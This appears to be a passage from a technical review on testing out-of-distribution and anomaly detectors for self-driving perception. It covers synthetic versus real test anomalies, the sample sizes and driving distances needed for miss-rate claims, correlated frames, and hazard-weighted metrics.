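The strongest evidence that synthetic and real results agree comes from Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They painted 42 kinds of object, such as armchairs and zebras, into Cityscapes images. They tested 40 segmentation networks on these images and on the real photographs in RoadAnomaly21, using entropy or the largest logit as the unfamiliarity score. For 656 synthetic images that people had selected for realism, the Pearson correlation between synthetic and real results was about 0.8 on AUROC, FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve. It was somewhat lower for all 23,040 synthetic images.

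This experiment compares networks and keeps the score fixed. A network that handles street scenes well tends to do better on both sets, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether an energy score would beat a Mahalanobis score on real roads. The painted regions also span a quarter to half of the image's shorter side. Loiseau and colleagues picked RoadAnomaly21 for the comparison because its objects are similar in size, which leaves small, distant obstacles untested.

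As a control, Loiseau and colleagues also painted cars, a known class, into the scenes. The networks responded to these much as they did to real cars, and quite differently than to unknown objects, so painting alone did not make an object look unfamiliar. But none of these networks had trained on painted objects, and a network trained on them may have learned to recognise traces of the painting.

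### Training and testing on pasted objects

Many of the best segmentation monitors train on synthetic outliers, and a common recipe is AnomalyMix. In the version that Hölle and colleagues use, it has four steps:

1. Cut an object out of a separate image collection, choosing a class that the training data lack.
2. Paste it at a random place in a training image.
3. Label its pixels as OOD and all other pixels as normal.
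4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the segmentation network's features.

Other methods follow the same idea with objects from COCO. All of them label only the pasted pixels as anomalous, so a classifier can fit the training data by detecting either unknown objects or traces of pasting. Testing on pasted objects, as in Fishyscapes Static, cannot reveal which of the two it learned to detect, even if the test objects come from a different collection.

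The classifier of Hölle and colleagues estimates a likelihood ratio, which makes the problem easy to calculate. The ratio says how much more common a pixel's features $x$ are among pasted objects than in ordinary streets:

$$LR(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{pasted})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})}$$

Suppose pasting leaves a trace in the features of 99% of pasted pixels, and the same trace occurs in 0.1% of normal pixels. Suppose also that the look of a mattress is 50 times as common among pasted objects as in ordinary streets, and that trace and look are independent within each group. The same mattress then gets two very different ratios:

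$$LR_{\text{pasted mattress}} = 50 \times \frac{0.99}{0.001} = 49{,}500, \qquad LR_{\text{real mattress}} = 50 \times \frac{0.01}{0.999} \approx 0.5$$

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that has learned to recognize the traces left by pasting objects into images would rate a real mattress as slightly more typical of ordinary streets than of anomalies, because the mattress lacks those traces. The same detector would score very well on a test with pasted objects.

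Hölle and colleagues acknowledge that pasted objects only approximate real ones and may bias the classifier. They train it to assign high uncertainty to features unlike any in its training data. Their method also scores high on real anomalies, which shows that a network can learn more from pasted objects than how to detect traces of pasting.

De Jorge and colleagues tested three methods before and after training with pasted COCO objects, and their results show both effects. The table gives the best pixel-level $F_1$ over all thresholds.

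| Method | Fishyscapes Static (pasted) | Lost and Found (real) | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles (real) | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies (real) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RPL | 21.0% → 83.8% | 5.4% → 58.0% | 46.0% → 89.7% | 50.2% → 73.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 65.4% → 82.7% | 45.5% → 70.9% | 69.3% → 90.0% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
| RbA | 58.2% → 67.0% | 63.7% → 69.7% | 92.8% → 94.9% | 86.5% → 84.7% |

Before training with pasted objects, RPL ranked last on all four sets. Afterwards it ranked first on Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are also pasted, but still last on every real set, though only narrowly on the obstacle set. A developer relying on Fishyscapes Static would therefore have chosen RPL. The training did improve detection of real objects in all but one case, so testing on pasted objects exaggerates a real improvement.

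Familiar streets could also explain RPL's lead, because its training images and Fishyscapes Static both use Cityscapes. The painted test set that de Jorge and colleagues made from Cityscapes partly tests this. On that set, after the same training on pasted objects, RPL trailed Mask2Anomaly, 82.1% to 88.3%. RPL lost its lead on similar streets, which suggests that pasting mattered, although the objects also differed.

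Testing on painted objects can also be circular if the detector was trained on them. When RPL was trained on painted COCO objects instead of pasted ones, its score on the painted Cityscapes set rose from 82.1% to 87.6%. On real data, its score rose from 58.0% to 69.5% on Lost and Found but fell from 73.4% to 62.7% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies, so the gain on painted objects did not indicate whether detection of real ones would improve.

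Testing on new synthetic objects doesn't make a test independent of training if both sets of objects are made the same way. In a drone study, *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection*, Blei, Jourdan and Gählert (2022) merged rendered 3D models into real aerial photographs, using five models for training and three others for validation. With their training method, a measure of how well the object detector separates unknown objects from known ones rose from 0.184 to 0.556. But the known objects were photographs and the unknown ones were renderings in both stages, so some of that gain may come from recognising renderings.

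Contest rules can keep entrants from learning the look of synthetic objects in advance. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) describes a test that combines real driving images with synthetic raindrops, light flares and objects, and its rules forbid training on images from generative models. As another safeguard, De Jorge and colleagues added synthetic versions of known objects to their test, so that an OOD detector would lose points for flagging everything synthetic.

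### Generated weather and attacks

Filters are the easiest way to produce synthetic data, but crude filters can give misleading results. Loiseau and colleagues measured how well several image sets predict the accuracy of their 40 networks in real fog.

| Test images | Correlation with accuracy in real fog |
| --- | --- |
| Cityscapes with a simple fog filter | 0.70 |
| Cityscapes without fog | 0.78 |
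| Cityscapes with physics-based fog | 0.82 |
| Foggy scenes from the diffusion model SDXL | 0.89 |

Clear images predicted the segmentation networks' accuracy in fog better than images with the simple fog filter did. The choice of diffusion model also matters, since the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a correlation of only 0.77. For night scenes it reached 0.85, more than double the correlation for ordinary daytime images. These figures concern segmentation accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about OOD detectors, but they show that images that look foggy to a person can still be poor substitutes for images of real fog.

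A driving benchmark presented at the AST software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine OOD detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. The families score an input by its distance from training features, by its estimated density, by how badly a network reconstructs it, or with a generative adversarial network. Software generated all the OOD inputs by applying three weather changes and four adversarial attacks. Distance-based detectors did best and density-based detectors came a close second, while the other two families gave less consistent results.

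The finding supports using distance-based detectors to detect those seven alterations. The agreement between simulated and real driving images makes it less likely that the result depends on one dataset. The finding does not extend to new objects in the scene, such as a mattress, because none of the seven alterations adds one. It would extend to real fog only if the same detectors ranked in the same order on real foggy recordings. Adversarial attacks are even less like ordinary hazards, because they require an attacker.

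### Anomalies in a simulator

In April 2026, *AD4AD* tested eight anomaly detection methods from industrial inspection on AnoVox, a dataset from the CARLA driving simulator. The version it used has 1,850 frames from ten road scenes, and about 15% of the frames contain an unexpected object at a critical point on the road. The methods were trained only on normal frames. The table shows four of the methods, all using DeiT-Small as the feature network.

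| Method | AUROC for whole frames | AP for pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dinomaly (reconstructs features) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| FastFlow (estimates feature density) | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| PatchCore (distance to stored features) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CFA (distance to adapted features) | 0.72 | 0.47 |

PatchCore identifies the frames that contain anomalies almost perfectly but is very poor at locating the anomalies within them. *AD4AD* attributes this to PatchCore's memory of image patches, which does not record where in the image each patch belongs. Another possibility is that the frames with anomalies also differ from normal frames in other ways, for example in the surrounding traffic. This is easy to check in a simulator, which can render the same frame with and without the anomalous object. If PatchCore's score for the frame stays high without the object, something else in the frame is causing the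 high score.

A small version of Dinomaly kept the pixel AP of 0.66 while using 38 MB of memory and taking 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. The larger version, which uses DeiT-Small, tended to miss small or distant objects, and curves in the road disturbed its anomaly maps.

*AD4AD* concludes that these methods transfer successfully to road scenes, but its experiments show this only for simulated roads, since both the training and test frames came from CARLA. It criticises Fishyscapes for relying on artificial anomalies and prefers AnoVox because it places objects more realistically, but the objects in AnoVox are just as artificial. Training in the simulator removes one shortcut, because the same renderer produces both normal and anomalous pixels. Without a real test set, however, the ranking of the eight methods remains unverified.

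### Training on painted objects, testing on real ones

In a March 2026 study, Ilyas and colleagues used synthetic outliers for training and real obstacles for testing. They painted the outliers into street scenes and trained object detectors to treat them as one extra class, "OOD". The extra class addresses the problem of detectors drawing no box around unknown objects. The table compares their method with VOS, which makes its outliers in feature space, and with a detector trained only on the normal classes, whose boxes all count as OOD.

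| Training | RoadObstacle21: objects found | False boxes | Lost and Found: objects found | False boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known classes only | 25.5% | 144 | 28.7% | 3,932 |
| VOS | 2.9% | 17 | 17.3% | 921 |
| Painted outliers | 85.2% | 471 | 64.6% | 2,565 |

With the painted outliers, the detector found far more real objects, but it also produced about one false box for every correct one on RoadObstacle21 and about two on Lost and Found. On RoadAnomaly21, the version without outliers found slightly more objects, 61% against 57%, but produced more than five times as many false boxes.

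Overlap between training and test objects could have inflated these results. ChatGPT had suggested the 90 kinds of object to paint, and 20 of them also occur in the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained. AP fell by at most 1.5 points for one object detector. For another, it fell by 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it fell by 4.1 points when they instead removed 20 kinds that do not occur in the test sets. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from less variety in the training data.

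Unrealistic painted objects can help train a network to detect anomalies and still be a poor test of whether it will detect real ones. When Loiseau and colleagues trained RbA on painted objects, hand-picked realistic images and the full set gave almost the same result on real anomalies, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 84.9% and 84.8%. For testing, however, the hand-picked images agreed better with real data than the full set did.

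### What synthetic tests offer

The clearest argument for synthetic tests is safety. It would be irresponsible to put a mattress in front of fast traffic to test whether a vehicle detects it, but a simulator can render the scene at any speed. Synthetic labels also take little work to produce. They are exact to the pixel for pasted, rendered and simulated objects, but for painted objects they are only as accurate as the model that draws the outline.

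Synthetic data also let researchers change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which real recordings rarely allow. De Jorge and colleagues painted the same 25 kinds of object into three sets of real street images: Cityscapes, Indian roads, and streets in bad weather or at night. The table shows results for Mask2Anomaly after training with pasted COCO objects.

| Streets | Best $F_1$ | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
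| --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 88.3% | 0.5% |
| Indian roads | 81.0% | 1.0% |
| Bad weather and night | 70.8% | 6.2% |

Since the kinds of object did not change, the drop must come mostly from the surroundings. Anomalous pixels kept high anomaly scores in all three sets, while the scores of normal pixels rose in unfamiliar conditions. In one image, the night sky scored particularly high.

De Jorge and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection tests should use streets like those in the training data, because vehicles will operate in areas that the training data represent well. Such tests isolate the ability to recognise objects, but they miss most of the false alarms that the detector would raise at night or in a new city.

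Loiseau and colleagues propose using synthetic tests early in development to discard weak networks before paying for real recordings. The correlations they report support this use for networks. For OOD detectors, screening on the pasted sets would have correctly eliminated softmax confidence, but a strict cut-off on Fishyscapes Static could also have eliminated Dirichlet DeepLab, which had the highest AP on real obstacles.

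## How many anomalies a detection claim needs

Premise 5 requires test anomalies to be numerous as well as realistic. The number needed depends on the claim, and the simplest claim is that the miss rate is below a given limit.

### A test without misses

Suppose an OOD detector with a fixed threshold catches all $n$ anomalies in a test. If its true miss rate were $p$ and the anomalies were independent, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. A developer can claim a miss rate below $p$ with 95% confidence once that probability is at most 5%:

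$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$ this is about $3/p$. If the detector misses one or two anomalies, the test needs more anomalies, because the probability of that many misses or fewer must still be below 5%.

| Claimed miss rate | Anomalies needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
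| below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The developer has to choose the number of misses allowed before the test starts. Suppose the plan is to test 299 anomalies and allow no misses, but the detector misses one and the developer extends the test to 473 anomalies with one miss allowed. This second chance raises the probability that a detector with a true miss rate of 1% will pass from 5% to 7.6%. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn against this kind of extension in road tests.

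A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 anomalies. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) calculates how large a test must be to pass good detectors more often. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 samples if no misses are allowed. For a detector with a true miss rate of 0.05% to have an 80% chance of passing a test of the same claim, the test needs 19,439 samples and allows up to 12 misses.

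If a detector catches 95 of 100 anomalies, the exact 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. This interval excludes only miss rates that would produce five or fewer misses, or five or more, with a probability below 2.5%. A detector advertised on this evidence as catching 95% of anomalies might therefore miss about one in nine.

RoadObstacle21, with 388 labelled obstacles, is large enough for some comparisons. Maximised entropy missed 177 of them, which gives a confidence interval of about 41% to 51% for its miss rate. Road inpainting missed clearly fewer, at 131, with an interval of 29% to 39%. SynBoost missed 185, and the difference of eight from maximised entropy could easily be chance. Both methods ran on the same obstacles, so the fair comparison uses only those that one of them found and the other missed. A difference of eight is significant at the 5% level only if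 there are at most 12 such obstacles.

Small subsets give much less precise estimates of error rates. *The missing link* (2021) estimates how often a perception component makes one particular error in frames from the KITTI driving dataset that show a car ahead. The error rate was 5.2% in 1,479 nominal frames, with an upper bound of 6.7% at 99% confidence. In 67 frames from the "Crowd" condition, the rate was lower, at 4.5%, but the bound was 11.0%. That bound is probably too low, because it matches a normal approximation, which is unreliable for what must have been three errors. The exact 99% interval reaches 15%.

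### Frames of the same obstacle

These formulas assume independent observations. Thirty video frames of one mattress are not independent, because a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If there are $N$ frames in total, $m$ frames of each obstacle, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the outcomes of any two frames of the same obstacle, the effective number of observations is

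$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the measured miss rate. Take 100 obstacles with 30 frames each, and a detector that flags the obstacle in all 3,000 frames:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
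| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Longer recordings of the same obstacle add very little information. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, a video of one mattress gives no more information than two independent observations, however long it is. If the detector misses nothing in the test, $\rho$ can't be estimated because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is then to set $\rho$ to 1 and count each obstacle as a single observation.

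Obstacles in the same scene can also be correlated, because they share the light and the road surface. The next table shows, for three road datasets, how much the choice of unit changes the upper limit a developer could claim if an OOD detector found everything.

| Dataset | Unit | Number | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost and Found, test set | anomalous regions | 1,864 | 0.16% |
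| | scenes | 13 | 21% |
| STU | lidar scans | 9,982 | 0.03% |
| | sequences | 70 | 4.2% |
| DriveOSS, snow in the test set | sequences | 2 | 78% |

Counting each scene as a single observation is the most pessimistic choice. But even a correlation of 0.1 between frames in the same scene reduces the 1,203 frames of Lost and Found, which average 93 per scene, to about 120 effective observations.

Correlation between frames also affects how the miss rate per frame translates into a miss rate per obstacle. A vehicle needs only one timely detection to brake. Suppose an OOD detector misses mattresses in 10% of frames and has five frames to find each one. It misses a mattress in all five frames 0.001% of the time if errors are independent, but 10% of the time if it misses the same mattresses in every frame. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the second case because they know little about how errors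 in successive frames depend on each other. The miss rate per obstacle is then at most the lowest miss rate at any single distance.

### From anomalies to kilometres

The driving distance needed to collect these anomalies depends on how often a vehicle meets a relevant one. At an assumed rate of one per 10,000 km, collecting 299 anomalies takes about 3 million km. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 5% takes about 590,000 km, and a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 30 million km.

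A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 3 million km in a month. Searching the recordings would be harder, since they would last about 75,000 hours. Claims about particular conditions require more driving. If 2% of the driving takes place in snow, collecting 299 anomalies in snow would require about 150 million km, which would take the same fleet more than four years.

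The imaginary fleet comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The report uses the same formula, with miles in place of anomalies. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle is no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years.

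Kalra and Paddock also consider estimating the death rate to within 20%. This requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human death rate would take 400 years and 8.8 billion miles of driving. By the same reasoning, estimating a 1% miss rate to within 20% requires 96 misses, and therefore 9,600 anomalies and 96 million km of driving.

The mileage rule appears in ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. Its worked example requires a distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/A$ without a hazardous event, where $A$ is the acceptable rate per kilometre and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the same minimum from a binomial test. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its example. At 67% confidence, a claim of a 1% miss rate would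 need only 111 anomalies instead of 299, but an OOD detector that misses 1% of anomalies would pass a third of the time.

### Ways to reduce the distance

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening such road tests. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could replace road testing entirely.

One approach is to test components separately. Vaicenavicius and colleagues write the expected number of collisions as the number of obstacles times the probability of missing one, and estimate each factor from separate data. In one example, the target is less than one collision per million km with 90% confidence. If obstacles and misses are both half as frequent as their limits allow, the test needs 15,922 perception samples and 26,498 km of road on which to count obstacles.

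Vaicenavicius and colleagues call such numbers practically manageable, but they allow perception samples to come from laboratory experiments. At the assumed rate of one obstacle per 2,000 km, meeting 15,922 obstacles by driving would take about 32 million km, whereas a direct test would need only 2.3 million km without a collision. The saving therefore comes from staging the obstacles, which must be as hard to detect as real ones.

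Bayesian methods reduce the distance by giving weight to what the developer believed before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask only for a limited belief, namely a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. They then use the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it. After $n$ trials without failure, the probability that the failure rate is at most $p$ is at least

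$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

provided that $p$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, this method needs 69 million miles without a death where Kalra and Paddock need 275 million. With 10% prior confidence it needs 476 million.

The same formula works for anomalies. For a miss rate below 1% and a goal of 0.01%, the detector must catch 76 anomalies without a miss if $\theta$ is 90%, and 517 if $\theta$ is 10%. The 90% is hard to justify. A high AUROC on image datasets would be weak evidence for it, because results carry over poorly between datasets. Results from an earlier version of the detector are better evidence, but Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small software changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably.

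Importance sampling reduces the driving distance a test needs by sampling more of the conditions where failures are likely, then reweighting the results. Each result's weight is the frequency of its conditions in service divided by their frequency in the test. Suppose that 90% of anomalies in service appear by day, but the test uses 200 daytime and 200 nighttime anomalies. If an OOD detector misses two of the daytime anomalies and 20 of the nighttime ones, its estimated miss rate in service is 1.9%, compared with 5.5% without the weights.

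| | Share in test | Share in service | Weight | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| Night | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Overall, unweighted | | | | 5.5% |
| Overall, weighted | | | | 1.9% |

This method is common in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found no study that used it to shorten road tests. A route has too many relevant properties for anyone to know how often each one occurs. Scenario-based testing has a similar problem. It tests a list of situations and weights each result by how often the situation occurs per hour of driving, so a situation missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk.

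Redundancy can also reduce the number of anomalies needed. If a camera monitor and a lidar monitor each miss less than 3% of anomalies and their misses are independent, both miss the same anomaly less than 0.09% of the time. Showing that each monitor's miss rate is below 3% takes 122 anomalies, at 97.5% confidence each so that the joint claim has 95% confidence. Showing directly that the combined miss rate is below 0.09% takes 3,328. But the misses may not be independent, since a thin grey mattress lying flat on concrete might be hard for both sensors to detect, and checking for such shared failures requires more anomalies.

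### Types not yet recorded

A collection of road anomalies will lack some of the types that occur in service. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next anomaly belongs to a type not yet recorded. If $f_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once among $n$ recorded anomalies, then

$$P(\text{next type is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose that 60 of 200 recorded anomalies are each the only one of their type. Each of these 60 has a type that does not occur among the other 199, so about 30% of anomalies are of a type that a collection of this size lacks. *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* gives the general formula, in which types seen $k$ times have a total probability of about $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$, where $f_{k+1}$ is the number of types seen $k+1$ times and $n$ is the number of recorded anomalies.

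A miss rate measured on a random sample from service already includes the detector's performance on new types, because each of the 60 single anomalies was a new type when the vehicle met it. The 30% therefore doesn't invalidate that rate. It does become a problem when the developer has used the same 200 anomalies to train or tune the detector, which may then catch every recorded type but miss many others. If the detector misses 1% of anomalies of recorded types and 20% of those of new types, its overall miss rate in service will be $0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 6.7\%$.

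Anomalies whose type appears only once in the sample are the best available evidence of how a detector handles new types, provided the developer has not used the sample for tuning. Catching all 60 of them would support a miss rate below about 5% for new types.

The estimate depends on how finely the types are divided. Animals could count as one type, or dogs, goats and deer as three. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities further by sensor tilt and movement intensity split the same 1,533 recordings into 78 observed states and raised the share of data in rarely observed states. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five recordings. Pal and colleagues found a similar figure for hospital admissions but tested no driving data. For an OOD detector, a useful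 type is a group of anomalies that are about equally hard for it to detect, and a developer can only identify such groups by testing.

As developers record more driving, a smaller share of the anomalies they find are of new types, but this share often falls slowly. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, where the goal is to work out how many random draws it takes to get every kind of coupon at least once. If there were 100 equally common types of road anomaly, a developer would need about 757 anomalies to be 95% confident of having seen every type. If one anomaly appeared every 10,000 km, collecting that many would take about 7.6 million km of driving.

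Some types of real anomaly are more common than others. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if many rare events each cause trouble, finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 nevertheless requires assessing the risk from rare cases. The same paper adds that a rare case is not necessarily difficult for a network, even if it was absent from the training data.

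### Why the interval may not hold in service

All the intervals above describe the population from which the test anomalies came. Most road datasets contain staged or selected anomalies, so that population is not the one a vehicle meets. The argument has four steps:

1. An OOD detector has a different miss rate $p_s$ for each kind of anomaly $s$, such as a box by day or a dark tyre at night.
2. Its miss rate in service is the average $\sum_s w_s p_s$, where $w_s$ is the share of each kind in service.
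3. A test measures $\sum_s v_s p_s$, where $v_s$ is the share of each kind in the test. When people stage objects or pick photographs, they determine $v_s$.
4. A larger test narrows the interval around the second average. It does not bring the second average closer to the first.

If a detector finds 1,000 independently staged objects in daylight without a miss, its developer can claim a miss rate below 0.3% for such objects. But if 30% of the anomalies in service appear at night and the detector misses half of those, its miss rate in service is at least 15%, and testing another million daytime objects would not show this.

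The most direct fix is to draw the sample from recordings of ordinary driving in the intended area over all seasons. The interval then applies to later driving as long as the anomalies, the detector and its threshold stay the same. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, which biases samples in safety-critical settings.

A developer who cannot sample anomalies from service can instead reweight the test results by how often each kind of anomaly occurs in service. This requires knowing those frequencies, testing every kind, and assuming that the test anomalies of each kind are as hard to detect as those in service. If the test omits a kind, the detector could miss every anomaly of that kind, which would add the kind's full share of service anomalies to the miss rate.

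The developer doesn't need exact frequencies if no kind is more than $r$ times as common in service as in the test, so that $w_s \le r v_s$. The miss rate in service is then at most $r$ times the miss rate in the test. With 299 detections, no misses and $r = 5$, the developer could claim a miss rate below 5% in service. This bound still assumes that each kind is as hard to detect in service as in the test, and it fails if the test lacks a kind that occurs in service.

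A developer could also deliberately make the test harder than service. The upper limit would then apply to service without any weights. But an object that people find hard to see is not necessarily hard for an OOD detector, so the developer would need evidence that the test is harder for the detector.

*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) bounds the probability that a navigating robot makes an unsafe misdetection at any time during a run in a new environment, without treating frames as independent. The paper states that this guarantee holds only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the calibration environments.

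Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing a developer needs when it is not sure that results from one city apply to another. In their example, a vehicle has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough to support the claim there. A developer who is certain that the vehicle is no less safe in city B needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, the developer needs about 19 million miles in B, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

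## Detection metrics weighted by hazard

Premise 6 of the inference from benchmark to road is that an average score tracks harm. This premise can fail. Suppose two OOD detectors, X and Y, run on the same 100 anomalies, of which 90 are minor, such as a plastic bag on the verge, and 10 are serious, such as a mattress in the lane at motorway speed. Suppose also that a serious anomaly counts $w$ times as much as a minor one.

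| OOD detector | Minor anomalies caught | Serious anomalies caught | Plain count | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 88 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 93 | $88 + 5w$ |
| Y | 78 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 88 | $78 + 10w$ |

X leads when every miss counts equally, but Y leads if a serious miss counts more than twice as much as a minor one. AUROC also gives every anomaly the same weight.

The case for weighted metrics has three premises of its own:

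1. Misses differ in harm.
2. Developers can estimate that harm before the vehicle goes into service.
3. The weights change which OOD detector they would choose.

Some misses are more harmful than others, but many evaluations ignore this. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), which shares authors with the paper on out-of-model-scope inputs, gives an example with traffic signs. Mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is less severe than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit, yet tests of classification monitors usually count the two errors equally.

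Weights do not always change the choice. If Y had also caught 88 minor anomalies, it would lead at any weight.

### Distance, size and time to collision

The simplest weights are geometric. Inverse-distance weighting, for example, counts an object 10 metres away five times as much as one 50 metres away. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether such weights make detection metrics better predictors of driving performance. They ran 16 lidar object detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training) in the same simulated car, drove each along 36 routes in CARLA, and correlated each metric with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines route completion and infraction penalties.

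| Metric | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average precision, weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | lower than without weights |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The distance-weighted metric predicted collisions best, but its improvement over the unweighted metric could be due to chance. With only 16 object detectors, the approximate 95% interval around the unweighted correlation of 0.903 runs from 0.74 to 0.97. Distance weighting also favoured cautious driving that completed less of the route, which explains its weaker correlation with the driving score. All the objects were ordinary traffic participants, so the experiment does not cover unknown debris.

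Distance is an incomplete measure of hazard because it does not account for whether the vehicle can still escape. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes two scenarios in which a robot is nearly the same distance from an obstacle but has three escape routes in the first and none in the second. The paper's alarm uses a stress signal that was about 70 times higher in the second. In 2,000 new scenarios, it gave a usable warning of 213 of the 309 collisions that braking could have prevented. A set of 15 distance-based detectors warned of 146, with the same 10% limit on false alarms. Neither method is an OOD detector, but the result suggests that weights based on distance alone would be inaccurate for many hazards.

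An object's size is a poor guide to its hazard. Pixel metrics weight objects by their size in the image, so an OOD detector can miss a distant brick and still have a near-perfect average precision. Weighting by physical size would be no better, because a parked van would count for more than a child. Metrics that require a certain overlap between the predicted and true boxes also penalize the same position error more for small objects. If the predicted box is half a metre too far to one side, the overlap (intersection over union) is 60% for a car 2 metres wide but only 9% for a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide. The nuScenes Detection Score, from a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, avoids this by using the distance between the centres of the boxes.

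Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. A mattress in the lane 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) is two seconds away. A box on the verge 10 metres ahead has no time to collision because the car will pass it, but weighting by distance would rank it above the mattress.

A weight that keeps rising as time to collision falls gives the most credit to flags that come too late to prevent a collision. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s needs 52 metres to stop, so it will hit a mattress 50 metres ahead even if it brakes at once. The impact speed would be 5 m/s, or 12 m/s if the car braked 0.4 seconds later. A more useful weight would peak shortly before the last moment at which braking can prevent the collision.

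Time to collision also predicts crashes only moderately well. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) tested several risk measures against the collision labels of the DeepAccident dataset. Time to collision separated scenes with and without a collision with an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.793 for the paper's own learned score. Weights based on time to collision would therefore often emphasise the wrong scenes.

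### Metrics based on the planned path

A planner can supply the weights instead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects nearby. They run it once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the objects $A(s)$ that an object detector reports, and compare the two predictions:

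$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0 < \Delta \le T} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\big)$$

The result is the planning KL-divergence (PKL). KL-divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 if they are identical. Suppose that the planner, when told of the mattress, gives a 90% probability to stopping short of it and 10% to driving on. If the object detector misses the mattress, these probabilities swap. The divergence for that moment is

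$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

Missing a mattress on the verge adds nothing if the planned path stays the same.

Philion and colleagues set no weights for distance or speed, but missed vehicles raised PKL more if they were close or fast. In a survey, people compared two sets of detection errors in the same scene and chose the more dangerous one. PKL and the nuScenes score ranked each pair differently, and 79% of 730 responses matched PKL's ranking. This is evidence that PKL's implicit weighting matches human intuition about danger, but not that it predicts accidents. Some comments also suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task.

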